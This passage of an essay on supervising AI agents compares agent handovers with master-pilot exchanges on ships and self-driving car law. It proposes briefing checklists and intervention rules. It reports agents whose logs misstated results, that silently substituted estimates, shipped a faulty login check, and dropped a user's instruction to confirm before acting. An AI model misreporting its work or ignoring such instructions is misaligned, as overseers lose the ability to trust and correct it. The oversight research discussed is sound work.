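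Hidden errors of this kind have reached the public. An agent from Lovable, a service that builds apps, wrote a login check that blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of real incidents, reports that more than 170 apps went live with the flaw and that one of them exposed 18,697 user records.

Most agents also give the supervisor a log or summary of what they have done. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested how useful these are, using an agent that operates a web browser. In the first of three studies, each with 12 people, one question was how much a family with two young children would save on annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 answers were wrong. The most common error, which occurred six times, was that the agent failed to find the youth price and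 used an estimate instead. Only three people noticed this.

The log can be wrong. One person in the same study asked for a pizza and some side dishes. The agent's log recorded three items in the shopping basket, and the person believed it, but the basket held two. A master who doubts a pilot can look at the radar or out of the window, but a supervisor who reads only the log is relying on the agent for the facts needed to check it. To get independent evidence, the supervisor has to open the basket or query the live database.

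In the second study, the researchers replaced the long log with one of three shorter displays and asked people whether finished answers were right. People identified 39 per cent of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 per cent with a written summary linked to screenshots, and 65 per cent with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display came with different questions, which may explain some of the difference. But people's comments also suggest that the display mattered. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, although a reasonable process can still contain a wrong number.

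For the third study, the team built a new display around the checklist. People found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy barely improved, and when they missed an error they were more confident than before that the agent was right. Showing people the plan in advance does not seem to solve the problem either. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a study by He and colleagues, which found that involving users in planning did not lead them to trust the agent appropriately.

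### What the agent lacks

The aquarium task also shows what an agent may not know. Washington state residents could buy cheaper tickets, and the agent assumed that the family lived elsewhere. The users knew where they lived but had not thought to mention it, and only two of the 12 noticed the assumption. Ticket prices also varied from day to day. The three people who noticed this each wanted a different calculation, so the right answer depended on the user's preference, which the agent could not have found on the aquarium's website.

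Masters and pilots in the Canadian study made the same kind of mistake when they assumed the other side knew or would ask. But both have spent years on ships, and each can guess much of what the other would consider important. An agent has only its training, its instructions and whatever its tools return. It may have no information about which customer is about to cancel, what went wrong last time, or whether the folder called "old" holds the only copy of something. It can also lose what people have told it, as Summer Yue found when her agent dropped the instruction to check with her before acting on her email.

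Several participants in the first study also changed what they wanted once they saw partial results, adding dishes to an order or asking for a table. An agent working alone overnight would have continued with the original request.

Supervisors, in turn, have to guess what information the agent is using. Perry and Ammari (2026), in *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*, interviewed 16 American drivers of partly automated cars and found that they had developed their own theories about how the cars worked. One thought the car stopped at the crest of a hill because it could not see the road beyond. Another believed it needed other traffic around it to keep working. The drivers used these theories to decide when to trust the car, but had few ways to test them. An agent's supervisor can at least ask what it has taken into account, though the answer is also generated text and may be incomplete.

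### Why watching is poor preparation for taking over

A person needs all three levels of awareness to take over a task safely. Someone who has been doing the work already has them, because with each action they expect a certain result and confirm or correct that expectation within seconds. A person who has only been watching can follow events without forming any expectations.

The master of the Cosco Busan had full authority to take over from the pilot. Doing so at 08:28 would have required him to find out, in about two minutes, which gap the pilot wanted, where the ship was in relation to it, how the current was moving the ship and which way to turn. The NTSB found that he was unprepared to take over because he had never insisted on hearing the plan. It also thought he might already have been too late to take over safely.

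Researchers described this weakness in automated systems long before AI agents existed. As Dissanayake and colleagues recount, Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in her work on the "ironies of automation" that automating routine work turns people into supervisors and deprives them of the practice they need when the automation fails. Later studies found that people monitor reliable systems less, and that high automation can leave them unable to tell what state a system is in. One person whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment reported "getting rusty" at coding.

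A supervisor who takes over from an agent halfway through a job has to find out which files it has changed, what is still running and which assumptions it has made. A participant in the browser study said that if they did not check the agent's work immediately, it was hard to go back. Others wanted to return to the step where an error occurred, correct it and let the agent continue.

Because most software can wait, supervisors can usually stop the agent first and work out what it was doing afterwards. Stopping it helps less if it was halfway through moving customer records between databases, since neither copy may be usable until somebody finishes the job. Working out what it did also takes time. Participants who fixed the hidden errors took an average of 10.8 minutes on each small piece of code. At that rate, a supervisor could get through about 44 pieces in an eight-hour day, far fewer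 than an agent can produce overnight.

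## The handover

Stopping an agent gives its supervisor time to catch up, but somebody still has to take over the job. A proper handover has four parts: an offer, a briefing, an explicit acceptance, and a known moment from which the new party answers for what happens. On a well-run ship's bridge, the master asks whether the pilot is ready, the two talk through the plan, the pilot says "I have the conn", and an officer logs the time. If people leave out a part, nothing looks wrong at first, because the rudder responds the same way whoever gives the orders.

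### The master-pilot exchange

IMO's *Recommendations on training and certification and on operational procedures for maritime pilots* (2004) is the international guidance on briefing a pilot. Governments choose whether to make it binding. Under the guidance, the master and pilot should exchange information at the start of every pilotage. The master hands over a pilot card, a sheet of data about the ship that includes how it turns and stops, and reports any machinery trouble, faulty equipment or weakness in the crew. The two discuss the weather, depth, currents and traffic. They agree on a plan, including what to do if it fails, and on the tugs, the berth, the mooring and which language to speak on the bridge.

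Arriving ships often have no time for this, so the guidance recommends that port authorities place the boarding point far enough out to allow time for it. Under the guidance, the exchange also continues throughout the passage, and the card can aid conversation but can't replace it.

The International Maritime Pilots' Association (IMPA, 2021) also advises its members that they need not sign a ship's pilot card, because a signature could count as confirmation that the data are accurate. The figures usually describe a new ship in the open sea, and the same ship will handle differently with a fouled hull in a shallow river. A pilot can therefore accept the conduct of a ship without vouching for everything the master has said about it.

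If the master is absent, unwilling or unable to give the information, the pilot has to judge whether it is safe to continue. A pilot who continues should adjust to the missing information and report the master's refusal. A pilot who thinks it unsafe should decline to proceed, advise the crew on anchoring and notify the authorities. When one pilot relieves another, IMPA recommends that the outgoing pilot repeat the master's information to the incoming one in the master's presence, and ask the master to confirm it. Ships that call every week should get a shorter exchange focused on what has changed since the last visit.

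In the 1990s, practice on ships in Canadian pilotage waters seems to have fallen well short of this. In the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's survey, 77 per cent of masters and 90 per cent of officers said that informative handover briefings took place "always" or "often", but only 40 per cent of pilots agreed, and 5 per cent said "never". The question covered handovers from master to pilot, between pilots and from pilot to master, so people may have had different ones in mind. But pilots told interviewers that on some ships the exchange was just a handshake, and that some foreign masters took the pilot's arrival as a chance to sleep and returned only to sign the pilot's card at the end.

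The Board blamed much of this on habit. Neither side prepared a briefing because neither expected one. The Board recommended a compulsory exchange with fixed contents, in which the pilot would get the master's agreement to the plan and ask the officer of the watch to report the ship's position relative to it.

### Takeovers that nobody announced

On 5 August 1990 the chemical tanker Lake Anina left its berth in Montreal with a pilot aboard and tried to turn downstream. The master kept conduct of the ship, believing that familiarity with the vessel mattered most for the turn, and relied on the pilot for advice. They had not settled what advice the pilot would give, and they had different ideas about which helm and engine orders the turn required. The master's ideas prevailed. The tanker grounded outside the channel, over a pipeline buried in the river bed.

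The Transportation Safety Board of Canada found that this was a pattern when it investigated an accident to another vessel, the Enerchem Fusion. In several serious accidents on the St Lawrence and Saguenay rivers, masters had taken the conduct while a licensed pilot was on the bridge, without making their intention clear. The Board wanted masters to establish the transfer "clearly and unambiguously before commencing a critical manoeuvre", though it did not object to them handling their own ships.

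Some captains took over secretly. One pilot told the Board that captains had given the helmsman orders that differed from the pilot's own, and that the pilot found out only by looking at the rudder indicator. This had nearly caused collisions and groundings, and the pilot had started carrying a tape recorder. A master, by contrast, described being left to berth a ship by a pilot who had got it into a difficult position. The pilot said the ship needed tugs, and when the master replied that it always berthed without them, the pilot walked out of the wheelhouse.

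Confusion over whose plan is in force can also mean that nobody acts. In November 2013, the cargo ship Claude A. Desgagnés was approaching a lock at Iroquois, Ontario. The master and the pilot both knew that the ship had to slow down, but they preferred different methods. According to *Canadian TSB reports on Seaway grounding* (Blenkey, 2014), neither of them slowed it, and it struck the lock's approach wall and ran aground.

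People can easily make the same mistake with an agent. Suppose a supervisor notices an error in a file and corrects it by hand while the agent is still running. The agent read the file ten minutes earlier, so its next edit restores the error. The supervisor took control of the file, but nothing in the agent's input showed this. The supervisor could have prevented the problem by pausing the agent first and telling it about the correction before it resumed.

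### The loss of the tug Biter

An explicit handover can still fail because the briefing left something out. On 24 February 2023 the passenger ship Hebridean Princess was returning to a dock at Greenock, in Scotland, with two tugs to help. Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) reconstructed what happened in *The capsize and sinking of the tug Biter* (2024).

The master and pilot had agreed in their exchange how to turn the ship and back it through the narrow dock entrance. At 15:08 the master handed control to the pilot. They had not discussed the risks of using conventional tugs, which can capsize if a moving ship drags them sideways by the towline, or the port's guidance that a ship with such tugs attached should keep to 2 or 3 knots. The pilot also did not hold the separate briefing with the tug masters described in the port's guidelines.

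By 15:26 the Biter was running alongside the ship's starboard quarter with its lines attached. To get behind the ship, it had to peel away and turn 180 degrees. The pilot had worked mainly with a more manoeuvrable type of tug and had never seen this done. He thought the Biter was already astern and ordered it to pull back. The Biter's master asked whether the pilot wanted him "swinging off" first. The question could have exposed the misunderstanding, but the pilot said yes and repeated the order.

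The ship was doing 4.6 knots, which gave the tug just over ten seconds to complete its turn. The tug was about a quarter of the way through when the lines tightened and pulled it over, and both of its crew died.

At 15:18 the pilot told the tugs that the ship was slowing to 3 knots, then ordered the engines to dead slow ahead. The master had given the pilot a card with a table of engine orders and speeds, which listed a predicted speed of 4.9 knots for that setting. Nobody compared this figure with the 3 knots the pilot had given the tugs. About three minutes before the accident, the master told the pilot that the ship was doing just over 4 knots, but did not know that this was dangerous for the tug.

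MAIB concluded that the incomplete exchange left the master and the bridge team unable to monitor and challenge the pilot's plan effectively. A fuller exchange would have given them and the tug masters a chance to object, though they might not have taken it. The investigators doubted that anyone involved understood how dangerous the manoeuvre was, and the Biter's master may have been content with the speed. Other causes included a restraining rope on the tug that did not hold and gaps in the pilot's training.

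### Whether to write the plan down

After the tanker Irving Nordic turned too early in the St Lawrence in 1991, the Transportation Safety Board of Canada asked the transport department to make the pilotage authorities publish official passage plans showing, among other things, where ships should turn. An officer with such a plan could check the pilot's actions against it. The board's file on the request, *TSB Recommendation M94-34*, records the 26-year argument that followed.

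The department refused in March 1995, saying that it had no legal power to give the authorities such an order and that a plan would be "of limited, if any, practical value". The right moment to turn depends on the ship's speed and loading, the wind, the current, the ice and the other traffic, and nobody can know all of these in advance. Tankers chartered by Imperial Oil already received a short plan for entering Halifax, but they rarely followed it exactly. In many places, a pilot who had just boarded would have to attend to traffic at once and would have no time to go through a document.

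The Board replied that the department had missed the point, which was to help the rest of the bridge team detect an unsafe turn. The Board's argument is better. A plan is useful even when the ship departs from it, because the departure gives the officer a reason to ask why. IMO's guidance allows for such departures, since it describes any passage plan as "a basic indication of preferred intention". But the department was right that an officer who had to query every small deviation would soon stop asking.

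By 2005 the Board thought the problem largely solved, because it had counted only two accidents in ten years in which a ship with a Canadian pilot had set out without an agreed plan. In November 2012 the bulk carrier Tundra grounded on the St Lawrence. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Lack of communication between pilot and bridge team contributed to 2012 grounding* (2014) says that the master and pilot had exchanged technical data before departure but had not discussed their passage plans, and it lists fatigue as another cause. The Board reactivated the recommendation in 2015, and this time wrote to the pilotage authorities directly. By March 2021 all four had published plans or something similar.

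The authority on the Pacific coast met both sides' concerns by publishing safe corridors with a cautionary zone. The corridors mark out all the safe water near the route, and an alarm sounds on the pilot's portable computer if the ship's predicted course enters the cautionary zone. The pilot can manoeuvre freely inside the corridor, and the bridge team still knows when there is cause for concern.

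Supervisors could use corridors for agents too. An agent may revise its list of steps many times in an hour, and nobody will check every revision. A limit such as "write only to the new database, and stop if the record counts differ" stays the same however often the steps change, and ordinary software can enforce it.

### When a driver has to answer again

On a ship, the master's responsibility never fully passes to anyone else. MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships* reports that IMO's new code for autonomous ships keeps this rule even when the master is ashore. Automated driving seems to be the only field where the law sets a precise moment when responsibility moves between a person and a machine's maker.

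Most partly automated cars do not raise the issue because, as Perry and Ammari explain, their drivers must watch the road the whole time, even while the car steers and accelerates. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* covers cars that can drive themselves without anyone watching the road. While an authorised self-driving feature is engaged, a person who could take control but is not doing so is the "user-in-charge", and commits no offence through the way the car drives. According to the law firm SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*, a company called the authorised self-driving entity is responsible instead, and a public register shows which company it is.

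When the car needs the person to take over, it issues a transition demand, which *Welcoming the Automated Vehicles Act* (2024), by the transport safety group PACTS, defines as a timed demand to assume control. The person's immunity, which covers criminal offences, ends when they take control or when the time runs out, even if they have not touched the wheel. Under a separate British statute of 2018, the insurer pays people hurt by a car that was driving itself.

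Two further provisions would be useful for agents. The authorisation of each feature must specify how a person engages and disengages it, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, so there should be little doubt about which mode the car was in. Under section 51 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, if the authorities change or withdraw an authorisation, a person who still relies on the old one can keep the immunity in certain circumstances. An agent's supervisor is in a similar position when a developer updates the model during a job without telling anyone. These parts of the Act were not in force when it passed, and the government plans to start the full scheme in the second half of 2027.

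Under UN Regulation No. 157, the standard for cars that keep their own lane on motorways, a driver normally has at least ten seconds to respond to a transition demand, the car's request that they take back control, before the car starts bringing itself to a stop. The car keeps driving in the meantime. At 130 kilometres an hour, the highest speed the regulation allows, it covers about 360 metres in ten seconds.

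Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton measured how long drivers take to resume control in a simulator experiment with 26 people, published in 2017. Half of the drivers who had been watching the road took back control within about 4.6 seconds, and half of those who had been reading did so within about 6.1. The slowest response took 25.7 seconds. In a 2014 simulator study, Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after taking back control. Ten seconds is enough for most people to take back control, but some will miss the deadline, and many who meet it will steer badly for the next half-minute.

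Supervisors of agents need far longer to take over than drivers do. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers took minutes to find and fix a hidden error. An agent can usually wait until somebody is ready, whereas a car has to set a deadline because it is moving and cannot safely stop just anywhere.

### What an agent and a supervisor should tell each other

A briefing between agent and supervisor should cover the goal, the steps done, the actions still pending, what nobody can undo, the permissions the agent holds, and any doubts. The list is adapted from the master-pilot exchange in shipping, which has no real equivalent to permissions because a pilot doesn't bring access credentials aboard.

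Suppose a company is moving 1.2 million customer records from an old database to a new one. An agent copies them overnight in 120 batches of 10,000. At 01:40, after 75 batches, it finds dates such as 03/04/2021, which could mean 3 April or 4 March, and calls the supervisor. The supervisor takes over, resolves the ambiguous dates and hands the job back at 03:10. The table shows what the agent and supervisor should tell each other.

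| Item | Agent to supervisor, 01:40 | Supervisor to agent, 03:10 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Copy all the records, then switch the website to the new database | Copy all the records, but leave the switch to the supervisor |
| Steps done | Copied batches 1 to 75; cancelled batch 76 partway and removed its records | Corrected 4,100 dates from batches 1 to 75, in the new database only |
| Actions pending | A timer will switch the website at 06:00 | None; the supervisor has cancelled the timer |
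| Cannot be undone | Deleted the old address table after copying it; the only other copy is in the 22:00 backup | Nothing new |
| Permissions held | Can read, change and delete data in both databases | Can read the old database and add records to the new one |
| Doubts | Treated every date as day first, which may be wrong for American customers | Has not checked customers who joined before 2015 |

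The timer is the most dangerous item to leave out of the first briefing. Without it, the website would switch at 06:00 to a database with 450,000 customers missing, even though nobody had given an order since the evening. The most dangerous omission from the second briefing would be the corrected dates. If an agent was not told about them and copied the early batches again as a precaution, it would overwrite all 4,100 corrections, which exist only in the new database.

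The supervisor should check the agent's briefing. They can quickly check the number of records in the new database, which should be exactly 750,000. They should get the list of permissions from the system that grants them, since at PocketOS even Crane did not know what the agent's token could do. Like a pilot who declines to sign the card, a supervisor can take over the job and record which facts they have and haven't checked.

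Handing the job back to the agent requires a different test. IMPA's method of repeating information aloud works between two pilots because each can tell from the other's answer whether they have understood. An agent can restate the new rule for dates perfectly and still fail to apply it. The supervisor would learn more by giving the agent twenty dates with known answers, including some in American format, and checking the results before it works on batch 76.

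Acceptance should also change what each party can do. When the supervisor types "I have the migration", software should remove the agent's ability to write to either database. When the agent resumes, software should restore only the permissions in the right-hand column. Otherwise the agent can still change the databases after handing over authority, and both parties can give orders at once.

### Errors during and before the handover

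The supervisor was asleep at 01:40, woke at 02:05 and accepted the job at 02:20, after making some checks. During those forty minutes, each side could easily have treated the other as in charge. Markaj, Jobs and Gehlhoff (2026), in *World-Model-Aware Responsibility Allocation in Heterogeneous Logistics Systems*, describe the same gap in automated warehouses and ports. They distinguish three ways for control to fail: nobody holds it, it is halfway through a transfer, or those who hold it are working from conflicting information. For a transfer stuck halfway, they propose requiring the receiver to send an acknowledgement to complete it. They simulated only one scenario, in which two vehicles headed for the same loading point. It tested conflicting information, so it provides little evidence about the acknowledgement.

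Whoever offers the conduct should keep it until the other party accepts. The agent therefore had the conduct until 02:20, but it should only have held things steady, by starting no new batches and suspending the timer. British driving law makes a person answerable once the time runs out, even if they have not responded. That would be a poor rule for agents, because it would encourage developers to send a warning at night and treat silence as consent. If nobody was on call, the fault lies with the deployer who arranged the work that way, but the case is different if a supervisor was on call and ignored the message.

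Some errors come to light only after the handover. Suppose the agent had also cut every surname to twenty letters and left this out of its briefing. The supervisor finishes the job the next day and switches the website over, and customers complain. The supervisor did not make the error and is at fault only if a reasonable check would have found it. But the agent did report its doubt about the dates, so a supervisor who went ahead without resolving it would be at fault for that decision. The same reasoning applies when control passes from the supervisor to the agent. If the supervisor forgets to mention the 4,100 corrections and the agent overwrites them, the supervisor is at fault, although the agent ran the command.

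None of this changes what the company owes its customers. A carmaker that puts its name on the British register agrees to answer for the car, but nobody takes on that duty when an agent accepts a job. The people and companies behind the agent still answer for the job after the supervisor hands it back to the agent at 03:10.

Responsibility should not depend only on who had control when the damage occurred, because that would reward anyone who gave up control just beforehand, like the pilot who walked out of the wheelhouse. In 2022 the American road safety regulator, NHTSA, examined 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot had hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot had given up control less than a second before the impact. NHTSA's reporting rules account for this by covering crashes in which the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. A fixed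 window like that would not work for a database, where a wrong date may go unnoticed for months. The company would need a log that shows, for each change to a record, whether the agent or the supervisor had control at the time, and what was said about it in the last briefing.

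## The right and the duty to intervene

A handover needs both parties to agree. If a pilot is steering towards a shoal and will not change course, the master has to decide whether to take back control of the ship without that agreement. Since the 1840s, judges have been working out when a master has the right to do this and when it is a duty.

### The limits on interference

Most of the doctrine comes from the English Admiralty judge Stephen Lushington. In *The Argo*, decided in the late 1850s, he said that a master had no right to interfere with a pilot unless the pilot was drunk or plainly incapable, there was a danger the pilot did not foresee, or there was some other great necessity. In *The Peerless* (1860), he called justified interference "very rare" and warned that a "double authority" would cause many accidents. But if the pilot was drunk, or was steering for the vessel's "certain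 destruction", he thought the master ought to step in. Quick reprints both passages.

American courts adopted a shortened form of the doctrine. One night in December 1889, the steamer Oregon was going down the Columbia River with a pilot on the bridge and none of the ship's officers on deck. The pilot mistook the anchor light of a sailing ship, the Clan Mackenzie, for the light on Coffin Rock and steered for it. The Oregon struck and sank the Clan Mackenzie, killing two of its crew. In *The Oregon* (1895), the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that a master may advise a pilot and may displace one who is drunk or "manifestly incompetent". It criticised the master for leaving the pilot in sole charge, since an absent master can neither advise nor displace the pilot.

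That list leaves out the danger that a sober and competent pilot has not noticed, which is probably the commonest reason to intervene. Judge Learned Hand put it back in *Union Shipping v. United States* (1942). He quoted *The Argo* as the generally accepted limit and remarked that *The Oregon* had given it in "somewhat truncated form". (Quick's notes describe Hand as a Supreme Court justice, but he sat on the federal appeals court in New York.)

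The case of the Brimanger shows how little time there can be to intervene. In December 1929 two tugs were towing the ship, whose engines were under repair, through a drawbridge at Aberdeen, Washington. About 50 feet from the bridge, the master saw that they were going to hit it. The pilot wanted to drop the anchor, and the master warned him about the county and city cables buried in the river bed. The pilot answered that they would otherwise run down the bridge, and the crew dropped the anchor. The ship cleared the bridge, but the anchor tore out the cables, and their owners claimed $3,092. A majority of the Washington Supreme Court blamed the ship in *Grays Harbor County v. Motorship Brimanger* (1933). According to Quick's notes, the court also said that a master may displace an obviously incompetent or drunk pilot, but has to do so only if the pilot is making an obvious mistake.

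### May, must and merely speak

Lushington wrote his list in *The Argo* as exceptions to a ban. In *The China* (1868), Justice Swayne wrote that a master must interfere in nearly the same situations. If both were right, a master would have almost no discretion, because nearly every situation that allowed a takeover would also require one. The Washington court's version leaves a little discretion, since a master may replace a drunk pilot who is still steering safely but does not have to.

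The duty to speak begins much earlier than the duty to take over. In *The Lochlibo*, Lushington said that a master who suggests a different course to the pilot is not interfering, but one who calls out a helm order is. William Choate, an American referee, relied on this distinction at the trial stage of *Homer Ramsdell Transp. Co. v. Compagnie Generale Transatlantique* (1894), in the federal Circuit Court in New York. When the steamer La Bretagne stopped turning in midstream, its master suggested it might be better to stop. The pilot thought there was still room, and the ship hit the pier. Choate held that the master had done his full duty by pointing out the danger, because the pilot should have known the currents far better than the master did.

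A master who says nothing is in a worse position. *Jure v. United Fruit Co* (Fifth Circuit, 1925) concerned a longshoreman working on a ship moored in the Mississippi. By his account, the steamer Atenas passed so close and so fast that the moored ship broke loose, and a piece of its mooring gear struck him. The Atenas had a compulsory pilot, and its master was on the bridge. The court ruled that a jury could find the master negligent for failing to warn the pilot in time. The ruling mattered because, in this kind of action, the shipowner did not have to pay if the pilot alone was at fault.

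The table combines these decisions, although the courts did not agree on every point.

| What the master sees | Speak to the pilot | Take over |
|---|---|---|
| A method the master would not have chosen | Allowed | Not allowed |
| A danger that the pilot has considered and thinks avoidable | Required | Only if the peril becomes extreme |
| A danger that the pilot has not noticed | Required | Required if a warning does not work |
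| A drunk pilot who is still steering safely | Allowed, but of little use | Allowed, probably not required |

A master can also go beyond advising the pilot without taking over. In an 1874 opinion quoted in *The Oregon*, the heads of Trinity House said that in exceptional circumstances a master should not only urge precautions on the pilot but insist on them. Quick writes that a master who displaces a compulsory pilot must ask for another pilot or settle the matter with the first one before proceeding.

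### The argument against divided authority

Lushington's case for a high threshold rests on roughly four premises:

- A ship can follow only one set of helm orders, so two conflicting sets are more dangerous than either alone.
- The pilot usually knows the water better, so a master who overrides the pilot will usually be wrong.
- If masters may interfere whenever they disagree, they will do it often, and pilots and helmsmen will start to expect it.
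- Masters can recognise the rare real emergencies while there is still time to act.

*Camp et al. v. The Marcellus* (1860), from the federal Circuit Court in Massachusetts, is a good example of the first premise. The ship Marcellus was entering Boston harbour at dusk under a pilot, who saw a schooner ahead and sent the mate forward to look. The mate shouted to the schooner to luff, or turn towards the wind. The helmsman of the Marcellus thought the shout was for him and turned the wheel, and the ship hit and sank the schooner. Justice Clifford blamed the mate's "officious and unauthorized interference". The mate had not been trying to overrule the pilot, but his shout still acted as a second set of orders.

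But this premise only rules out two people giving orders at once. If the master announces a takeover and the crew then ignore the pilot, only one person is in command again, apart from a few seconds of confusion. Clifford himself wrote that a master who sees an obvious mistake about to cause a collision should speak up.

Lushington also had a reason that no longer applies. In *The Maria*, which Choate quotes, he worried that the shipowner would lose the old defence of compulsory pilotage if the master interfered. Parliament later abolished that defence, but lawyers went on citing the cases.

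The weakest premise is that masters can recognise an emergency in time. Danger to a ship often becomes obvious because the room to avoid it is running out. A master who waits until destruction is certain may be unable to prevent it.

### Algoma Verity

On 8 January 2025, the bulk carrier Algoma Verity was carrying salt up the Delaware River to a terminal above Philadelphia. It needed 38.5 feet of water, and the dredged channel was 40 feet deep and 295 feet wide. This account comes from the NTSB's *Grounding of Dry Bulk Carrier Algoma Verity* (2026).

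A second pilot boarded at about 17:42 to relieve the first. The first pilot told him that the ship needed a lot of rudder and that he should start and check each turn early, then left the bridge at 17:45. About a minute later the ship strayed just outside the right-hand edge of the channel. The master noticed but said nothing, because the water there was deep enough. At 17:58 the ship left the channel again on the same side, and the master again said nothing.

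This time the pilot meant to be outside the channel, because he expected the current beyond the Benjamin Franklin Bridge to push the ship left, towards piers close to the channel, and he had found that the ship "wanted to dive to port". The ship passed under the bridge at 18:11 with its bow 140 feet outside the channel. By 18:12:35 the bow was 290 feet outside, the ship was slowing, and the pilot heard a rumble.

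| Time | Master | Pilot |
|---|---|---|
| 18:12:57 | Says that the speed is dropping. | Asks whether the engine is the problem. The master says no. |
| 18:13:56 | "We are out of the channel." | Agrees, but says it should not be that bad there. |
| 18:14:20 | Says again that the speed is dropping. | Does not reply. Six seconds later the ship stops, aground. |
| 18:16:45 | Says that they are out of the channel, then asks to stop the engine. | Orders the engine stopped. |
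| 18:18:02 | Says that they are "way out of the channel". | Thinks the ship will come round. By 18:19:25, after a push from a tug, it is moving ahead again. |
| 18:25:00 | Says that they are still outside the channel. | "We're coming back in." |
| 18:26:21 | Says that they are to the right of the channel. | Says that they are getting back in, and mentions mud. |
| 18:26:59 | Points out a channel buoy almost dead ahead, then repeats, "The buoy." | "We're going to be fine." |
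| 18:27:39 | Says repeatedly that the ship must come to port, that the water is shallow and that the ship is vibrating. | Agrees, but says he is running out of room. |
| 18:28:12 | Is about to take the conn, by his later account, when the crew hear air rushing out of the tank vents. | Gives a series of helm and engine orders. |

At 18:29 the ship stopped, hard aground and leaning to starboard. Nobody was hurt, but refloating the ship took three days and the repairs cost about $6.6 million.

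According to the NTSB, the probable cause was that the pilot took the ship into shallow water, likely because he overestimated the effects of the current and the ship's handling. Publicly available surveys showed depths of only 35 feet along the ship's track. The tide added 1.7 feet, less than half the predicted rise, which left the water nearly two feet too shallow. The Nautical Institute's *BRM under pilotage takes a dive* (2026) suggests the ship was probably diving to port because of suction between its stern and the nearby bank. If so, the pilot was making the problem worse by keeping to the right.

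By Choate's standard, the master had done his duty once he pointed out the danger, unless the peril was extreme. The peril was arguably extreme after the first grounding, because the ship had just hit the bottom where the pilot had said it should not be that bad. The master still gave four more rounds of warnings after the ship got going again. The ship began to slow for the second time just under three minutes after the first of these.

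The master had a much better opportunity to intervene earlier. After the first grounding, the ship was stopped or nearly stopped for about five minutes, with a tug beside it and the tide still rising. The pilot stopped the engine when the master asked, and the master could have insisted on keeping it stopped until they agreed on a way back into the channel. The NTSB instead emphasised the master's silence when the ship first left the channel, while conceding that the pilot might not have changed his plan if the master had spoken.

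It is uncertain how much damage a later pause would have prevented, since the NTSB does not report the damage from each of the two groundings separately. One accident can't show that masters generally wait too long, because nobody investigates a voyage on which the master worried, held back and had no accident. But the master of the Algoma Verity did recognise the emergency too late to act on it.

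### A rule for deciding

A simple calculation brings the two sides of the argument together. Intervene when

pL > s + qM

Here *p* is the chance of harm if nothing changes, *L* is the size of that harm, and *s* is the burden of switching, such as delay and lost work. The chance that harm follows a takeover is *q*, and the size of that harm is *M*. Hand proposed a similar formula for negligence in *Carroll Towing* (1947), comparing the burden of a precaution with the chance of an accident multiplied by the loss. The rule here adds *qM* because a takeover is a precaution that can itself lead to harm.

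Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an agent will do $100,000 of damage, that a bad takeover would do the same damage, and that switching costs $2,000. The expected loss from leaving the agent alone is $10,000. If the supervisor knows the job well and has a 5 per cent chance of causing the damage, taking over has an expected cost of $2,000 + $5,000 = $7,000, so the supervisor should intervene. If the supervisor has not been following the work and the chance is 15 per cent, the expected cost is $17,000, so the agent should stay in control. The two options have the same expected cost when the supervisor's chance of causing the damage is 8 per cent.

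The danger is the same in both versions, and only the supervisor's readiness differs. Lushington in effect argues that *q* is usually high for a master. That may be true of a master who has never seen the harbour, but briefings and careful monitoring reduce *q*.

The rule also needs a time limit. If a ship will run aground in six minutes, and the master needs two minutes to understand the situation and the ship needs a minute and a half to turn, the master has two and a half minutes to decide whether to take over. As that time runs out, the danger becomes clearer but a takeover becomes harder. The figures below are invented, and *L*, *M* and *s* have the same meanings as before.

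| Minutes left | *p* | *q* | Expected cost of leaving the pilot in control | Expected cost of taking over | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.05 | 0.05 | $5,000 | $7,000 | Ask the pilot, and keep watching |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.08 | $20,000 | $10,000 | Take over |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.50 | $60,000 | $52,000 | Take over |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 | $90,000 | $97,000 | Leave the pilot in control |

A master who waits for near certainty acts in the last minute, when a takeover makes things worse. Taking over with four minutes left has an expected cost of $10,000, compared with $52,000 with two minutes left. Waiting is worthwhile only if the master is likely to learn something and will still have time to use it.

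The best defence of the high threshold is that nobody on a bridge knows *p* or *q*. If masters tend to exaggerate the danger and overrate their own ship handling, a strict legal test corrects for both errors. But the master of the Algoma Verity does not seem to have had that tendency, and the Nautical Institute writes that even masters often hesitate to intervene when a local expert has the conn. If hesitation is the more common problem, a strict test makes it worse.

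### Two models of switching

Two papers from 2026 express this kind of calculation mathematically for machines. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that an agent's errors can lead to more errors. In one of its examples, a coding agent failed to read a file because it used the wrong path, although its own earlier search had found the right one. It later reported that a setup step was missing, although it had already read the code containing that step.

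They represent this with a Hawkes process, a type of model that researchers also use for clusters of cyberattacks. The rate of errors at any moment is a baseline plus a contribution from each past error, and each contribution fades with time:

rate now = baseline + sum of the fading contributions of past errors

Suppose the baseline is 1 error per 100 steps, each error adds 4 to that rate, and the addition halves every 20 steps. Just after an error, the rate is 5 per 100. Without another error, it falls to 3 after 20 steps and 2 after 40. A second error at step 20 would raise it to 7. In the rule above, a recent error raises *p*, and a period without errors lowers it until it makes sense to hand the job back.

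Yan and colleagues used two sets of agent records to test whether real errors cluster like this. Taking earlier errors into account improved predictions in both, although they call the analysis exploratory, and one of the test sets contained only 52 errors. They then trained a program to choose, in a simulation, how closely the human should check the work and how readily control should switch. It did better than leaving either the human or the agent in control throughout. When the agent started in control, the human had control 0.9 per cent of the time if errors were half as likely as standard to trigger others, 46.4 per cent at the standard level, and 73.6 per cent at one and a half times that level.

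Cost mattered just as much. Raising the human's fixed cost from 0.75 to 1.25 times the standard level cut the human's share from 76.0 to 13.7 per cent, and errors increased. When the switching cost was higher, whoever started in control tended to keep it.

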